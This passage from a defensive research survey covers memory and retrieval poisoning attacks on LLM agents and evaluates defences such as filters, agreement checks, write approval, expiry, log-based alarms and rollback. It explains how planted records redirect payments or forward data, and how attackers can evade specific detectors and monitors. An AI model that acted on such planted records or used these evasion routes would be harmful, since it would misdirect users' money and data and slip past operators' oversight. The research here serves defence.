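With one planted passage per question on HotpotQA, an adapted version of TrustRAG removed the false answer from 20 replies but added it to 20 others, so the number of replies containing it stayed at 60 out of 100. When the researchers read these 40 replies, they confirmed that the defense had prevented a false answer in 16 of the first 20 but had caused one in only 6 of the second 20. In the other 14, the model mentioned the false answer while questioning or rejecting it.

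A language model then judged whether each reply endorsed the false answer. By that measure, TrustRAG reduced successful attacks from 35 to 11, which made it look like the best defence tested, although it had looked useless before. These figures are imperfect too, because the judge was unsure about 9 of the undefended replies and 10 of the defended ones. It was also unsure whether most of TrustRAG's answers to ordinary questions were correct, so the defence's effect on usefulness is unclear.

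Dahal and Xiong also tested prompting the model to be cautious about unreliable evidence. Endorsement of the false answer rose from 35% to 61% on HotpotQA and from 42% to 55% on Natural Questions. This result and Leong's result for hardened prompts are good reasons to measure the effect of a general warning before adding it.

The number of planted passages mattered even more for filters that look for an unusual pattern of search scores. On HotpotQA, two such filters each caught 59 of 60 successful attacks that used one planted passage, but neither caught any of the 96 that used five. A single planted passage can stand out from the legitimate ones around it, but few legitimate passages remain for comparison when planted ones fill the context.

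### Agreement between records

Some defences compare records with one another instead of judging each one separately. A-MemGuard, for example, compares the reasoning that related memories lead to and treats a memory as suspect if its reasoning disagrees with the rest. This could catch a single false record when the agent has many good ones on the same subject. The comparison is impossible when the store holds only one record of a supplier's account, and it could help the attacker if most of the records are planted.

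*Tracing Target Answers in Poisoned Retrieval Corpora via Token Influence Attribution* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes TRACE, a detector that looks for words that strongly influence the model's answer and recur across several retrieved documents. The PoisonedRAG attack produces this pattern because it plants five passages with the same false answer. At its most sensitive setting, TRACE detected over 90% of these attacks on nearly all of the six models tested.

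Honest documents also often agree, especially when the answer is well known. At a more balanced setting, TRACE raised false alarms on about 13% of ordinary questions. The rate rose to 39% on 17 sets of documents chosen because several honest passages supported the correct answer.

An attacker can exploit either assumption. TRACE requires a phrase to recur in at least three documents even at its most sensitive setting, so a single planted passage like CorruptRAG's would probably go undetected. Several planted records could outnumber the genuine ones and defeat a check for disagreement. Agreement is better evidence when the records come from independent sources, as TMA-NM requires.

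Checking records one at a time can also miss fragments that are harmless individually but mislead the agent when it reads them together. *DriftGuard* (2026) cites an attack called MemCollusion that plants such fragments. The InceptionRAG attack worked in a similar way with documents.

### Control over what enters memory

A defence can also act when the agent saves something. *When Agents Remember Too Much* (2026) proposes AM-Sentry, which combines a policy on what the agent may save with a second check when it retrieves a memory. According to the paper's abstract, AM-Sentry dramatically reduces the success of GhostWriter, the paper's own attack, and keeps the agent useful. The second check is useful because it can catch records saved before the policy existed. But a policy based on what seems useful won't be enough, because MemPoison showed how an attacker can make a claim look worth saving.

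The agent can also ask the user to approve each write, which can work when the user knows the facts. A user would notice a note saying that they are 102 years old, but may not know whether a supplier has changed banks. The request should show the original passage and its source beside the proposed note, because the note alone may omit something important.

An example in *MemSecBench* (Chen, Xie and colleagues, 2026) shows how this can happen. On 30 May, an agent reads a supplier's document containing an attacker's payment instruction, which the document describes as a temporary procedure valid until 30 June. The agent saves the payment details but leaves out the end date, and on 13 July it sends a payment to an obsolete account. A reviewer who saw only the saved note would have no reason to ask about an end date.

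No published study seems to have measured how often people reject a poisoned memory when asked to approve it. The attacks on Gemini and OpenClaw that took effect only after an ordinary reply from the user suggest that a quick "yes" in a conversation is weak protection.

### Separate, read-only and expiring stores

Separate stores limit how far a bad record can spread. Private stores had this effect in the Tampere experiment and in Li and colleagues' tests of MINJA.

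The protection from separating stores depends on who the attacker is. A private store for each user keeps out other users, but the user's own agent can still read a hostile email and save a claim from it. Separate memory for each task would help in that case, because a note saved while sorting email would never reach a session that makes payments. However, the agent then couldn't apply what it learned in one task to another. Nobody seems to have measured this trade-off.

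The operating system also has to enforce the separation. Claude Code keeps a separate memory for each project, yet the package in Cisco's demonstration overwrote all of them.

Making a store read-only stops the agent from adding to it. This would protect team instructions that only people need to edit, but not an index that outsiders can add to by other means. In Leong's comparison, the agents had a tool for writing to the index but never used it in 5,040 runs. The false memo was there from the start, so making the index read-only for the agent would have changed nothing. Read-only memory would have stopped the agent from saving the rule, but not from finding the memo again later.

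Expiry deletes a record after a set time, which limits how many chances it has to cause harm. In the earlier calculation, a planted record had an 87% chance of working at least once in 30 sessions. If it expires after five sessions, the chance falls to about 29%. This assumes that the agent never copies the claim into a new record. If it does, and the new record gets its own expiry date, the claim can outlive the original indefinitely. A derived record should therefore expire no later than the record it came from. Expiry is also a poor fit for facts that stay important for years, such as an allergy. There seem to be no published measurements of how much expiry reduces attacks.

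MemLineage signs its entries, which could expose an edit like the one Cisco's package made, as long as the package couldn't also use the signing key. Signing doesn't help when the agent itself writes the false record.

### What logs can reveal

An operator who can't keep every bad record out could try to notice when the agent uses one. Many agents log their tool calls, and an attack through memory often leaves a recognisable sequence in the log, in which the agent reads a record and then sends data out.

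Leong (2026), in *Retrieval Observability Bounds on Provenance Detection for Agent Memory Poisoning*, tested whether this sequence could serve as an alarm. It was reliable in one direction, since a read came before the harmful action in all 289 successful attacks where the agent had to call a tool to get the planted text. A classifier trained on such logs separated successful attacks from failed ones almost perfectly.

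But that comparison used only sessions with a poisoned store, so it didn't measure false alarms during ordinary work. An agent that looks up a colleague's preferences before emailing them produces the same sequence as an attack. In tests on 13 models, the alarm went off in 24.7% to 57.6% of harmless runs.

Attacks are rare, which makes these false alarms a bigger problem. Let $\pi$ be the share of runs that are attacks, $r$ the share of attacks that the alarm catches and $f$ the share of harmless runs that set it off. The share of alarms that are real is

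$$\frac{\pi r}{\pi r+(1-\pi)f}.$$

If 1% of runs are attacks and the alarm catches all of them, only about 3.9% of alarms would be real, even at the lowest false alarm rate of 24.7%. Leong measured at most 3.85%, or at least 25 false alarms for each attack. An earlier version of the paper recommended the sequence as a first filter, but Leong withdrew that advice.

Checking the recipient didn't solve the problem. A rule against unfamiliar recipients flagged all 129 legitimate business emails to outside addresses, and a rule that required both signs still flagged 45%.

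Some attacks leave no such sequence because the software, rather than the agent, loads memory into the context, as Claude Code does with its index file. The agent doesn't call a tool, so the read doesn't appear in its call log. In tests of this setup, attacks succeeded in 50% to 82% of runs without producing the sequence. Having the software log its own reads would fix this. Leong notes that a common software-monitoring standard already has an entry type for such reads.

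Checks on single steps can also miss attacks that develop slowly. *AI Agents Can Now Remember and Hackers Can “Poison” Their Memories*, a Homeland Security Newswire article by one of the researchers, describes a University of Calgary study of 2,614 simulated attacks. Two of the four kinds of attack studied, slow drift and planted triggers, could get past evaluations of individual steps, and their effects appeared only in later interactions. A reviewer would have to compare the agent's behaviour over many sessions to notice them. Because the attacks were simulated, the study shows that this can happen but not how common it is in real use.

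### Repairing a poisoned store

A log that is poor at detecting problems can still help people investigate them. If an agent paid the wrong account and the software recorded which stored entries were in the context at the time, an investigator can start with those entries. Without that record, the operator might mistake the failure for a fault in the model, change the model or its instructions, and leave the false memory in place.

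*DriftGuard* aims to make the search more precise by measuring, while the agent is in use, how much each retrieved record contributed to a change in the agent's behaviour. This would help when the context holds dozens of records and only one is false.

Deleting the first suspicious record may not be enough. Four of the nine models in Leong's comparison saved the false memo under more than one name in all or nearly all of their undefended runs. GPT-OSS-20B, for example, saved the forwarding rule in one entry and the attacker's address, described as a monitoring service, in another, so deleting the rule would leave the address behind.

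Searching for the address and deleting every match would instead remove too much, because some of the Claude models had mentioned the address only in a warning. The cleanup also has to remove the original document, preferably first, because the agent may otherwise find it in the index and save it again.

MemSecBench measures how well agents can do this kind of cleanup. Each of its 310 cases first exposes an agent to malicious content during an ordinary task. If the content reaches memory, the benchmark makes two copies of the poisoned memory. An agent uses one copy during a harmless later task, which tests whether the memory causes damage. For the other copy, an agent's task is to clean the memory.

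Chen and colleagues ran the cases on 24 combinations of two agents, four memory systems and three models. The malicious content entered memory in 84.2% of cases and caused the intended damage in 50.3%. Cleanup succeeded in 56.1% of the poisoned cases. It counted as successful only if the agent removed or corrected the malicious content and kept every legitimate memory that the case required. The benchmark checked the memory itself rather than the agent's account of what it had done.

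All cases used the same neutral cleanup request, so the agent had to work out which record was wrong. An operator who already knows which record is wrong should do better. Still, the cleanup failed in more than 40% of cases, which suggests that asking an agent to tidy its own memory is an unreliable way to repair it.

The choice of memory system affected repair more than it affected the attack. Replacing an agent's built-in memory with another system changed the cleanup rate by up to 41.3 percentage points and the attack's overall success rate by at most 16.1. A company choosing a memory system should therefore test how well the system can remove bad records and how often it stores them.

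Rolling back to an earlier copy avoids having to find every bad record. If session $t_0$ saved the planted text, the last clean state is $M_{t_0-1}$. Restoring it removes everything saved since, including useful notes, but read logs can help recover some of them:

1. Mark $t_0$ as suspect.
2. Go through the later sessions in order, and mark session $t$ as suspect if $c_t$ included a record that a suspect session wrote.
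3. Restore $M_{t_0-1}$ and repeat the memory write $U$ for the sessions that aren't suspect.

Suppose session 3 saved the false note. Session 5 read it, and session 6 read a note from session 5. Session 4 didn't read the false note, and session 7 read only a note from session 4. The notes from sessions 3, 5 and 6 are suspect, while those from sessions 4 and 7 can be saved again.

This requires old copies of the memory, a log of reads and the records of past sessions, which some products delete after a while. If the planted line loads at the start of every session, all later sessions are suspect and the operator can recover nothing automatically. The procedure also misses influence that passed through another store, such as a build script that session 5 changed and session 7 read. The operator of a coding agent therefore also has to examine changes to the project over the same period.

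Restoring the memory doesn't undo a payment, recall an email or withdraw a published version of a product. The operator can also use the list of suspect sessions to identify which actions to check.

Defences that keep their own memory may need the same treatment. *Poisoning Self-Evolving Security Policies in LLM Agents* (2026) studies a defence that writes new security policies after it observes an attack. An attacker can stage a genuine attack that leads the defence to write a bad policy, without directly accessing the policy store. The policy may continue to block the original attack while causing a lasting loss of service. An operator who cleaned only the agent's memory would leave that policy in force.
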